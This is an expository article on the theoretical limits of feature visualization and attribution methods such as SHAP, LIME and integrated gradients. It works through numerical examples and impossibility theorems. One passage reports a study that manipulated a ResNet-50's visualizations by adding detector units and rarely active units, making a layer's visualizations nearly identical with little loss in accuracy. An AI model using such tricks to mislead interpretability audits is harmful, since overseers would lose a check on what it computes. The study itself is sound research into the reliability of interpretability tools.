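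A convex unit with a single pixel as input always has its maximum at one end of the pixel's range. Suppose the minimum is 0 at $x = 0$ and the maximum is 1 at $x = 1$. The activation can't rise above the straight line between these points, so $f(x) \le x$. Geirhos and colleagues compare that line with a function that stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises to 1. The two differ by 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, so every decoder is wrong by at least a quarter of the activation range for one of them. Without convexity, this minimum error was half the range, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest that convexity might allow an improvement of this size.

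Convexity alone allows almost no prediction. A function that stays at 0 until $x = 0.98$ and then rises steeply to 1 is convex, as is the straight line $y = x$. The two differ by 0.98 at $x = 0.98$, so every decoder is wrong there by at least 0.49 for one of them.

Convexity helps on some inputs. At $x = 0.1$ the activation must lie between 0 and 0.1, so a viewer who predicts 0.05 is off by at most 0.05. For any input below 0.5, the activation must be closer to its minimum than to its maximum. Above 0.5, it could be almost 0 or as high as $x$.

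This region shrinks quickly as we add pixels. If we move from the lowest image halfway towards any other image, a convex unit's activation can't rise above the midpoint of its range. These halfway images fill a half-size copy of the cube, which has $1/2^d$ of the cube's volume. That is a quarter for two pixels and $1/2^{154587}$ for CaffeNet. If the lowest image were a uniform mid-grey, the copy would contain the images whose pixels all lie between 0.25 and 0.75, so a photograph with one black pixel would fall outside it.

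### Affine functions

If a unit's highest and lowest activations are equal, the unit is constant, so the viewer knows its activation for every input. The viewer can also recover an affine unit with one input pixel, because two points determine a straight line. These are the only two classes for which Geirhos and colleagues prove that a viewer can always recover the whole function.

A second pixel is enough to prevent this. The function $f(x) = ax_1 + bx_2 + c$ has three unknown numbers, and the visualization supplies only two activations. Suppose the minimum is 0 at $(0, 1)$ and the maximum is 1 at $(1, 0)$. Then both of these functions fit:

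$$f_1(x) = x_1, \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - x_2.$$

For two white pixels, $f_1$ returns 1 and $f_2$ returns 0, so every decoder is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the functions. Each function has ties, but we can remove them by mixing in 1 percent of the other function, which leaves a difference of 0.98 between the two outputs.

An affine function on a square always reaches its minimum and maximum at corners. Recovery depends on which corners these are, and it succeeds when they are neighbours. If the minimum is at $(0, 0)$ and the maximum at $(1, 0)$, the second pixel can't raise the activation, because its value at $(1, 1)$ would then exceed the maximum. The pixel can't lower the activation either, because its value at $(0, 1)$ would then fall below the minimum. The pixel's weight must therefore be zero, and the other numbers follow.

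A viewer can't recover the function when its minimum and maximum are at opposite corners. Geirhos and colleagues state in their proof that a viewer can recover any function with its minimum at $(0, 0)$, but this is wrong if the maximum is at $(1, 1)$. Both $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ fit that visualization, and they differ by 0.8 at $(1, 0)$. The error doesn't affect their theorem, which doesn't cover this case. Any affine unit that responds to both pixels has its extremes at opposite corners, so recovery works only for units that ignore at least one pixel.

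With more pixels, an affine unit's visualization still shows the sign of each weight, because the highest image is white wherever a weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. The two activations give the total size of the weights, but the viewer can't tell how that total is divided among them. A unit that depends equally on all of CaffeNet's 154,587 input numbers can have the same visualization as one that depends almost entirely on a single number.

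Different limits on the search would reveal the sizes too. Geirhos and colleagues point out that when the inputs are unbounded, the best direction for an affine function is proportional to its weights, and that a regularizer could make recovery possible even with bounded pixels. Take the unit $2x_1 - x_2$, without the cutoff at zero, and the penalty $4(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$. The search for the maximum ends at $(0.25, 0)$ and the search for the minimum at $(0, 0.125)$. Multiplying the nonzero values by 8, which is twice the penalty's strength, gives the sizes of the two weights, 2 and 1. The penalty, which made a white pixel look grey in an earlier example, reveals these sizes only to a viewer who knows its strength and knows that the unit is affine.

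### A known limit on steepness

A function has a Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. For images, Geirhos and colleagues measure the change in input as the largest change in any pixel. A viewer who knows $L$ can use each known activation to bound the unit's activations on nearby images.

Consider again a unit with one pixel, a minimum of 0 at $x = 0.2$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 0.8$. The activation has to rise by 1 over a distance of 0.6, so $L$ must be at least 1.67. For any $L$, the activation at $x$ satisfies

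$$\max(0,\; 1 - L|x - 0.8|) \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \min(1,\; L|x - 0.2|).$$

With $L = 2$, the activation at $x = 0$ lies between 0 and 0.4, so a viewer who predicts 0.2 can't be wrong by more than 0.2. The table shows the smallest error bound that a viewer can guarantee over all inputs, and the share of inputs for which the activation could be above or below one half.

| $L$ | Guaranteed error | Inputs that could be on either side |
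|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 0.17 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 3.33 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 80% |

At $L = 2$, the uncertain inputs are those between 0.45 and 0.55. The guaranteed error is no better than the midpoint rule's when $L$ is 3.33 or more, because the pair of functions used to prove the basic theorem has a slope of 3.33 and so is within the limit. Even then, the viewer can make good predictions close to the two known points.

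These figures disagree with the paper in two places. For $L = 2$, Theorem 4 as printed implies an unavoidable error of at least 0.4, but predicting the middle of the allowed range is never wrong by more than 0.2. The proof constructs two functions that differ by 0.4, and a decoder can predict the midpoint between them, so the proof supports only half the printed bound. Geirhos and colleagues also say that judging high or low is possible "only for small $L$". In this example, a viewer can do so for every input only if $L$ has its smallest possible value, which forces the function to be a straight line between the two known points.

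With full-sized images, the limit has to be very tight to be useful. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1 and $L = 1$. The viewer can be sure that a photograph's activation is above one half only if every pixel is within 0.5 of the same pixel in the visualization, so a single black pixel where the visualization is white removes the guarantee.

Some networks are designed to have a known limit, such as the networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) studied in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*. The viewer then knows $L$, but whether it is small enough depends on the unit's range and the distance between the images. If the limit applies to Euclidean distance, two images of CaffeNet's size that differ by 0.2 in every number are about 79 apart. The limit would then improve on the midpoint rule only if the unit's activation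 differed by more than 39 between its lowest and highest images.

Serrurier and colleagues measured the quality of saliency maps, which show how sensitive an output is to each pixel. The maps had little noise and matched human explanations well. This is evidence that limiting a function's steepness makes individual outputs easier to explain, but the researchers did not test whether people could predict activations from a visualization.

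Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small malicious changes to its input, also tends to make the network less steep, but it doesn't provide a known $L$. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether someone could still manipulate the visualizations of a ResNet-50 trained this way. One of their methods adds a detector that distinguishes synthesized images from photographs, so that a unit can respond differently to each. A detector trained on another network's visualizations was still 99.19 percent accurate on those of this network. Their other method adds units that are inactive for nearly all photographs. It made the visualizations of a whole layer almost identical, while the network's accuracy fell only from 63.92 to 63.78 percent.

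This shows that adversarial training doesn't protect a network's visualizations from someone who can alter the network afterwards. The result is consistent with Theorem 4 because the added parts may make the network steeper.

### Are more linear units easier to interpret?

Geirhos and colleagues predicted from their theory that simpler functions should be easier to interpret, and tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had already measured how well people could interpret each unit in the two-photograph task.

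For each unit, feature visualization ran for 512 steps from each of the 20 photographs that activated the unit most. Each step gave one measurement, the angle between the current gradient and the next. An affine function has the same gradient everywhere, so its angle is always zero. Larger angles mean that the search keeps changing direction.

Units with smaller angles at the start of the search were easier for people to interpret. The rank correlation was $-0.36$ ($p = 0.001$), so differences in angle account for about 13 percent of the variation in the units' rankings. The correlation weakened as more steps were included. A global measure, the distance between the search's path and a straight line from its start to its end, showed no relationship with interpretability (correlation 0.02, $p = 0.86$).

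They call the evidence "very preliminary", which seems right. They calculated the correlation for many path lengths and highlighted the first few steps, where it was strongest. Unless they chose that length in advance, the $p$-value makes the result look stronger than it is.

The link to the theorems is also loose. A viewer can't recover affine functions of several pixels, so even perfect linearity wouldn't guarantee recovery. A constant gradient direction doesn't imply that a function is affine, either. The two functions behind the basic theorem each depend on one pixel and never decrease, so their gradients point the same way wherever they aren't zero. The experiment is better read as a test of whether linearity helps people in practice, and from the results so far, it might help a little.

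### Networks built to be more linear

Engineers can also build structure into a network instead of hoping that training produces it. An ordinary neuron starts from a weighted sum, which equals the length of its weights times the length of its input times the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replace this sum with

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \lVert x \rVert\, |\cos\theta|^{B} \,\operatorname{sgn}(\cos\theta),$$

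where the weights $w$ have length 1. With $B = 2$, an input of length 1 at 60 degrees to the weights produces 0.25 instead of 0.5. The output reaches its upper limit, $\lVert x \rVert$, only when the input points in the same direction as the weights. Training for high outputs therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images.

For one such unit, feature visualization would work perfectly. If we restrict the search to inputs of length 1, the input that activates the unit most is the weight vector. A viewer who knows $B$ can put that vector into the formula and predict the unit's activation on any other input. This works because the assumption fixes the shape of the function and leaves only a direction to find.

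The classifiers that Böhle and colleagues built for ImageNet don't satisfy this assumption. Each neuron computes two B-cos results with different weights and returns the larger. Both results can reach the upper limit, so a picture that maximizes the neuron's output may show only one of the two patterns. The neurons are also stacked in many layers, and one in a later layer can be a much more complicated function of the pixels.

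Böhle and colleagues show that the output of the whole network is nevertheless

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x,$$

a weighted sum of the input numbers in which the weights depend on the image. Researchers call this property dynamic linearity. It sounds close to affine, but the weights can be different for every image. The function $x^2$ has this form, with $W(x) = x$. So does any function of one pixel that returns 0 at $x = 0$, if we set $W(x) = f(x)/x$, and this includes both functions in the pair that defeats every decoder. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to networks that process graphs, notes that ordinary piecewise-linear networks allow a similar rewriting. B-cos networks differ in that training pushes their weights to align with the input.

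B-cos networks lose little accuracy. On ImageNet, a B-cos version of the DenseNet-121 classifier scored 73.3 percent, compared with 74.4 percent for the original, and longer training removed the difference. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, raising $B$ from 1.25 to 2.5 improved the explanations but lowered accuracy from 93.8 to 92.4 percent. Training and running the networks took up to 60 percent longer. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, later found a less compute-intensive way to convert already trained networks, including CLIP.

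To test the explanations, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine photographs from different categories in a grid and measured how much of the evidence for a category came from the photograph of that category. Explanations from the B-cos networks' own weights scored almost perfectly. This is good evidence about explanations of single outputs, but there is less evidence about hidden units. Böhle and colleagues checked 100 images for each of a few neurons and found that the highlighted regions consistently showed the same concept, such as wheels or faces. They did not test whether someone who had seen one highlighted wheel could predict the neuron's activation on an arbitrary photograph.

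### Sparse autoencoders as an assumption

Sparse autoencoders rest on an assumption about a whole layer. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than its layer has numbers by giving each feature a direction and having only a few active at a time. The layer's activations $a$ are then a sum

$$a = \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and most of the strengths $z_j$ are zero. Suppose a layer has two numbers and three features, with the directions "right", "up" and "diagonally up and right". The activations $(3, 3)$ could come from "right" and "up" together or from the diagonal feature alone. Sparsity favours the diagonal feature, because it needs only one active feature instead of two. The autoencoder learns directions that reconstruct the activations well while using few features at once.

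*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each sparse autoencoder design relies on a different assumption about how a network organizes concepts, and that this assumption determines which concepts the autoencoder can find and which it may miss. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) questions whether concepts are directions and considers the alternative that they are points.

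A single direction doesn't represent a continuously varying concept, such as the angle of a curve, well. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports a set of features in the second layer of a vision transformer that each respond to curves at a particular angle and together cover all angles. The researchers measured each feature's activation as they varied the angle, so they tested the description across the full range of angles instead of only where the feature activates most strongly. This is one of the more convincing ways to check what a feature detects, but someone must first guess the relevant property.

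The superposition hypothesis doesn't meet any condition of the theorems. It restricts how features combine inside a layer, but not how a feature depends on the image. Suppose a layer's activations are $f_1(x)$ times a fixed direction, where $f_1$ is one of the pair behind the basic theorem. A sparse autoencoder could describe this layer perfectly using one feature with activation $f_1(x)$. If the layer used $f_2$ instead, the description would be just as sparse and the feature's visualization would be the same. Researchers hope that learned features are more likely than neurons to respond to a single kind of input, so that viewers guess correctly more often, but they have to test this on trained networks.

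In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) fine-tuned ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a small dataset of photographs, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's last pooled layer. Flovik then applied activation maximization to the autoencoder's features. For a feature associated with golf balls, the image began as noise, developed circular shapes and ended up showing objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture.

Flovik then tested the features by editing the network's final weights. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to near zero but barely affected other categories. Another feature, which he named "tower", was active for both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but not on churches, perhaps because churches have other recognizable parts, such as stained glass.

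These edits show how a feature affects the output, whereas a visualization is supposed to show what activates the feature. They are also weak evidence for the sparse description itself, because ROME, an editing method that doesn't use sparse features, suppressed a category about equally well.

A more direct test is to construct data for which the assumption is true and see whether the autoencoder finds the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

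When every feature was equally common, three of the designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the directions (3 out of 3,200 in one case). The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 percent, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as happens in real networks, TopK found 43 percent and the other three found 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the features they found were common ones. Missing the rare ones is less surprising, since the rarest appeared only about three times in a million samples, but an auditor may care most about rare features.

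Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model such as Gemma-2-2B, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders for that model with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on an automatic measure of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. An autoencoder can therefore pass the usual tests without having learned the right directions.

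The comparison doesn't prove that trained features are no better than random ones, because one version left considerable room for learning. It let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, which can raise the direction's cosine with a true feature to about 0.6. Two random directions in this model's layer typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures aren't enough to validate the features, and their evidence supports this. They also cite earlier findings that the features depend heavily on the settings and the random start, so two researchers who study the same layer may visualize different units.

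### Guarantees for the units that training produces

All the guarantees so far have to hold for every function in a class. A more modest one would hold for most of the units that training actually produces. Let $T$ be the distribution of those units and $P$ the distribution of photographs. An average-case guarantee for a decoder $D$ would have the form

$$\Pr_{f \sim T,\; x \sim P}\bigl(|f(x) - D(\Phi(f))(x)| \le \varepsilon\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

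where $\Phi(f)$ is the visualization as before.

An invented example shows how much an added assumption could help. Suppose training always produced affine units with 100 pixels, and the size of each weight was independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and some limit. The visualization reveals the sign of each weight but not its size, so no decoder can guarantee an error below half the range. But the viewer can predict well by treating all the sizes as equal. If an image's pixels are on average 80 percent of the way from their values in the lowest-activation image to their values in the highest-activation image, the viewer predicts an activation 80 percent of the way up the range. This prediction will typically be wrong by about 2 percent of the range or less, as long as nobody chose the image with the weights in mind. The midpoint rule would be wrong by about 30 percent.

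Nobody knows $T$ well enough to prove such a result for real networks, and Geirhos and colleagues left the problem open. $T$ depends on the architecture, the data, the training algorithm and the random starting weights. Real networks also differ from the example in that the weights for neighbouring pixels are related and deeper units aren't affine.

Later theory has not filled this gap. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves related results about explanations of single outputs. It allows the viewer's assumptions to depend on how the model was trained, but it takes the learned function as given and doesn't analyse the training.

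Without such a theory, researchers can still estimate a decoder's average accuracy for one network from a random sample of its units, as in the experiments on people. With one random trial for each of 1,000 units, the estimate would be within about 4.3 percentage points of the true average, with 95 percent confidence. But another network, or the same one retrained from a different random start, has different units, so researchers would have to draw a new sample or assume that the average stays the same.

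## The same limit in methods that explain single outputs

An attribution is narrower than a feature visualization because it explains one output instead of a whole unit. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, for example, an attribution scores the applicant's income, debts and other details by how much each contributed to the rejection. But the best-known attribution methods have a similar problem. They also work on almost any function, and quite different functions can produce the same scores.

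### LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients

Suppose a classifier, given a photograph of a Labrador on grass, outputs 0.9 for "Labrador". We cover the dog, the grass or both with grey and run the network again.

| Visible parts | Output |
|---|---|
| Dog and grass | 0.9 |
| Dog only | 0.6 |
| Grass only | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a simple model to queries like these, usually one that adds up a score for each visible part. Versions closer to the original get more weight in the fit. With weights of 1 for the original photograph, 0.5 for each version with one part covered, and 0.25 for the fully covered version, the best fit gives the dog a score of 0.70 and the grass 0.20.

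SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. A feature's score is the average amount it adds to the output across the possible subsets of the other features. Uncovering the dog adds 0.5 when the grass is hidden and 0.8 when it is visible, so the dog scores 0.65. Uncovering the grass adds 0 when the dog is hidden and 0.3 when it is visible, so the grass scores 0.15. The scores add up to 0.8, the difference between the original output and the output for the fully covered photograph. In practice, SHAP usually fills in a missing feature with values from other data instead of grey, and the scores then add up to the difference between the original output and the average output.

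Both methods need only queries. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, also needs the gradient. The user chooses a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and each feature gets the score

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The integral averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Multiplying each feature's average gradient by the change in that feature makes the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

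*Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* summarizes the conditions on scores that Sundararajan and colleagues used to justify the method. A feature that never affects the function's output must score zero. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different predictions, that feature must have a nonzero score. Two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores. These conditions restrict the scores but not the shape of $f$.

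### One score for a rising and a falling function

Suppose a model has a single feature $x$, and consider two functions it might compute:

$$g(x) = x, \qquad h(x) = 6x^2 - x - 4x^3.$$

| $x$ | $g(x)$ | $h(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.84 |

Both functions return 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 1$, $g$ is rising and $h$ is falling. With one feature, integrated gradients adds up the slope between the baseline $x'$ and the input $x$, which always gives $f(x) - f(x')$. With a baseline of 0, both functions therefore get a score of 1. To get a slightly higher output, an applicant would have to increase $x$ under $g$ and decrease it under $h$, but can't tell from the score which change to make.

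SHAP has the same problem. If the values of $x$ in the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both functions have an average output of 0.5, so both get a score of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

These scores correctly account for the difference between the output at $x = 1$ and a reference value. But a positive score does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the output further.

### No better than guessing

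*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result for methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means the scores add up to the output minus a reference value, such as the average output. Linearity means the scores for a sum of functions follow from the scores for its parts. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. LIME need not be complete, and in the Labrador example its scores add up to 0.90 instead of 0.8.

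The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models, roughly one that includes models that behave in a chosen way near the input and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this requirement. We can then keep a model's behavior near the input fixed and change it elsewhere to give it any score we like. For example, a model might return 1 at $x = 1$ and be falling there, with an average output of 0.5 and so a SHAP score of 0.5. If we raise its output far from $x = 1$ until the average is 3, the score becomes $-2$, although nothing has changed near the input. We could do the same with a model that is rising at $x = 1$.

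Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that complete and linear methods can fail to improve on random guessing. If the same score fits both a rising and a falling model, a user who sees it can't do better than a coin toss on both. Geirhos and colleagues apply the same argument to feature visualization. In both cases, the existence of such functions does not show how often training produces them.

Their results apply to several practical tasks besides predicting local behaviour, such as identifying spurious features, which a model relies on but shouldn't. A function that rises from 0 to 1 before $x = 0.9$ and stays flat afterwards gets an integrated-gradients score of 1 at $x = 1$, even though small changes to the feature there don't change the output.

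Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, which they find can outperform many complex attribution methods. To learn what happens if $x$ increases from 1 to 1.1, we can evaluate the model at 1.1. Questions about a population need more queries. Suppose a bank wants to know what share of applicants would get a higher output if their income rose by 10 percent. It can estimate this share to within 2 percentage points with 95 percent confidence by evaluating the model twice for each of about 4,600 randomly chosen applicants. The estimate requires no assumption about $f$, but the bank has to specify the change and the population in advance.

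### More parameters than scores

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, had already found a conflict between two properties people want from a saliency map. They considered piecewise-linear networks, which divide the inputs into regions and compute $w \cdot x + b$ within each one. Weak dependence requires the map to depend only on the region's $w$ and $b$, so every input in a region gets the same map. Completeness, in their broader sense, requires the map and the input to be enough to calculate the output, or enough, together with a baseline input and its map, to calculate the difference between the two outputs. They conclude that no saliency map can satisfy both conditions for piecewise-linear functions in general.

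The proof is a counting argument. With $D$ features, the formula for a region has $D$ weights and one constant, but the map has only $D$ scores. Some different formulas must therefore share a map, and no rule can turn that map into the right output for both. For example, $2x$ and $2x + 1$ both have a gradient of 2, but at $x = 1$ they equal 2 and 3.

Counting proves this only if the map changes continuously with the weights and the constant, as any readable map should. Otherwise, the map could pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.25 and 0.71 become 0.2751. If completeness means that the scores add up to the output, the proof is simpler, because the output usually changes within a region while the sum of a fixed set of scores stays the same.

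The conflict disappears if the network has no constants, or if the input and the baseline lie in the same region, where the constant cancels.

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness but not weak dependence. In an example by Srinivas and Fleuret, a function computes $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. The scores from a baseline of $(0, 0)$ are as follows.

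| Input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three inputs, the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. The ranking changes because the path from the baseline crosses a region where the output is more sensitive to $x_2$, and this region makes up more of the path when the input is closer to the baseline.

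Their solution is to score the network's internal constants as well as its inputs. For a network of the usual kind, whose neurons replace negative totals with zero,

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x) \cdot x + \nabla_b f(x) \cdot b,$$

where $b$ now lists all the constants. The full set of scores satisfies both conditions, but it is hard to look at. Srinivas and Fleuret combine the scores into a single picture called FullGrad, and they acknowledge that this picture is a saliency map like any other and so can't satisfy both conditions either.

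### Advice that changes too suddenly

A rejected applicant usually wants to know what to change, which researchers call recourse. It also seems fair that applicants with nearly identical details should get nearly identical advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no attribution method can always satisfy both demands.

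In this setting, a user can move their features by at most a distance $\delta$ and wants to gain at least $\tau$. An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points in a direction that achieves this whenever one exists. It is robust if it changes continuously with the input. The theorem is that, for any positive $\delta$ and under mild conditions, there is a continuous function for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and robust. The user's gain must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the move, and at least one change in output must give a gain of at least $\tau$ where leaving the output unchanged would not. Users must also be able to move along some line segment longer than $\delta$.

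The function $f(x) = x^2$ shows why. Suppose users want to raise the output by 1 and can move $x$ by up to 2. Moving left works for anyone at or below 0.75, and moving right works for anyone at or above $-0.75$. The attribution must therefore be negative below $-0.75$ and positive above 0.75. If it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives users no direction even though either would work.

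Fokkema and colleagues also tested a program that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an input) all produced uniform maps. Darkening the background would have made the picture acceptable, but none of the maps showed this.

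This failure comes from requiring one continuous set of directions, and the theorem applies even when the attribution method knows $f$ completely. A counterfactual explanation, which gives a nearby input that would get the desired result, always provides recourse but can change abruptly between similar users. The abrupt changes disappear if the accepted inputs form a convex set, since the nearest accepted input is then unique and changes continuously, but few realistic models satisfy this assumption. Fokkema and colleagues find it more promising to show users several options, which seems sensible, since an applicant at $x = 0$ has two.

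### Accurate in one neighbourhood

Attribution methods often disagree about the same output. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain this by showing that eight of them, including LIME, a version of SHAP and integrated gradients, all approximate $f$ by a simple model near the input:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\, \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

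Here $\mathcal{G}$ is a class of simple models, usually linear, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution of changes $\xi$ to the input $x_0$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly the simple model fits. The methods differ only in the changes and the loss they use. In the one-feature example, integrated gradients uses points on the line from the baseline to the input and gives an average slope of 1 for both $g$ and $h$. The plain gradient uses a vanishingly small neighbourhood of $x = 1$ and gives a slope of 1 for $g$ and $-1$ for $h$. The slopes for $h$ differ because the two methods describe different parts of it.

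Han and colleagues then prove that no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood, unless $f$ is itself one of the simple models. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case loss that any simple model achieves over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is near $x_0$, its loss is at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood, because otherwise its worst-case loss would be lower than that of the best simple model.

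For $f(x) = x^2$ between $-1$ and 1, the best straight line is a flat one at 0.5, which is never wrong by more than 0.5, so $d$ is 0.25 with squared error. The line $2x - 1$ explains $f$ very well near $x = 1$, but at $x = -1$ it predicts $-3$ instead of 1, a squared error of 16. This limit is weaker than the theorem about feature visualization, because the bad neighbourhood may be far from the input the user asked about.

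The choice of neighbourhood in a test can largely determine which explanation method does best. Han and colleagues tested several methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features. For 100 inputs, they altered the features that each method ranked as least important, which should barely affect the output. When they replaced these features with zero, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients were among the best methods. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

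### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

Günther and colleagues study what a user learns from an explanation in general. They start with every function the user considers possible, keep those that match the known output, and then keep only those that also match the explanation. An explanation is informative if the last step reduces the set's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well its functions can fit random labels.

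If the user knows only that $f$ is differentiable and bounded, its gradient at one input is not informative. We can give any such function any gradient at that input by bending it in a tiny region around the input, without changing its values at a random sample of other inputs. Even knowing that $f$ is almost linear doesn't help. The function $x - 0.001\sin(5000(x - 1))$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, but its slope at $x = 1$ is $-4$. As $x$ increases from 1, the output falls only until $x$ is about 1.0003, and then rises again.

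Günther and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactual explanations of differentiable functions and for SHAP on decision trees. They also identify assumptions that make each method informative: limits on the function's slope and on how quickly the slope changes for gradients, a limit on the slope for counterfactuals, and shallow trees for SHAP. Alternatively, the developer could guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. They doubt that current methods could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act without such assumptions or guarantees.

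Under their definition, an explanation is informative only if it reveals something about the output at randomly drawn inputs. For differentiable functions in general, the gradient at one point doesn't narrow the possible outputs at any other input, so it isn't informative in this sense. A user who only wants to know which way the output starts to move as the input changes could still reasonably call the gradient informative.

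The table compares these explanations with feature visualization.

| Explanation | Information it keeps | A question it leaves open | An assumption that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | The highest and lowest inputs and their activations | How strongly will the unit respond to a new image? | A very tight limit on steepness |
| Integrated gradients | Average slopes between a baseline and the input | Will more of this feature raise the output? | The function is affine |
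| SHAP | The average effect of including each feature | Will more of this feature raise the output? | The function is affine |
| Gradient | The slopes at one input | What happens after a larger change? | A limit on how quickly the slopes change |
| LIME | A simple model fitted near the input | What happens outside that neighbourhood? | The function is as simple as the fitted model |
| Counterfactual | One input that gets a different result | Which other changes would leave the result the same? | A limit on steepness |

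Assuming that a unit is affine lets a reader learn more from an attribution than from a feature visualization. The images with the highest and lowest outputs show only the signs of an affine unit's weights. With integrated gradients, dividing each feature's score by the difference between the feature and its baseline value gives the weight. The constant can then be calculated from the output. One explained output is therefore enough to predict every other output, as long as no feature equals its baseline value.

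### Narrower tasks that attribution can do

Attribution can also show that a function depends on a feature without any such assumption. If integrated gradients gives a feature a nonzero score, the gradient for that feature must be nonzero somewhere on the path, so the function depends on it. The same is true of the usual form of SHAP, if the calculation is exact. An auditor could use this to show that a lending model uses applicants' postcodes. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, because the dependence may occur far from the applicant in question.

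A score of zero proves much less. The function $x - x^2$ returns 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives $x$ a score of 0 at $x = 1$, although the output varies with $x$ between those points. An auditor would need other evidence to show that a model ignores postcodes.

Locating the part of an input that matters is another modest task, and it may be enough for some purposes. *Signal or noise?*, which evaluates attribution methods on networks that classify electrocardiograms, points out that highlighting a region doesn't show which of its features matter. If a map highlights the T-wave, part of each heartbeat's trace, the network may be using the wave's height, its shape or the interval that ends with it. The maps also correlated only moderately, at 0.52, between networks trained on the same data from different random starts. The study treats this as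 a reason to doubt the maps. However, networks with similar accuracy can compute different functions, so some of the disagreement may reflect actual differences between the networks.

A correct attribution also doesn't show that a feature is related to what the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose one sensor records a patient's heartbeat plus electrical interference, and a second sensor records only the interference. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first, so a nonzero score for the second sensor is correct because the model uses it. But a doctor would be wrong to conclude from that score that the interference is a symptom.
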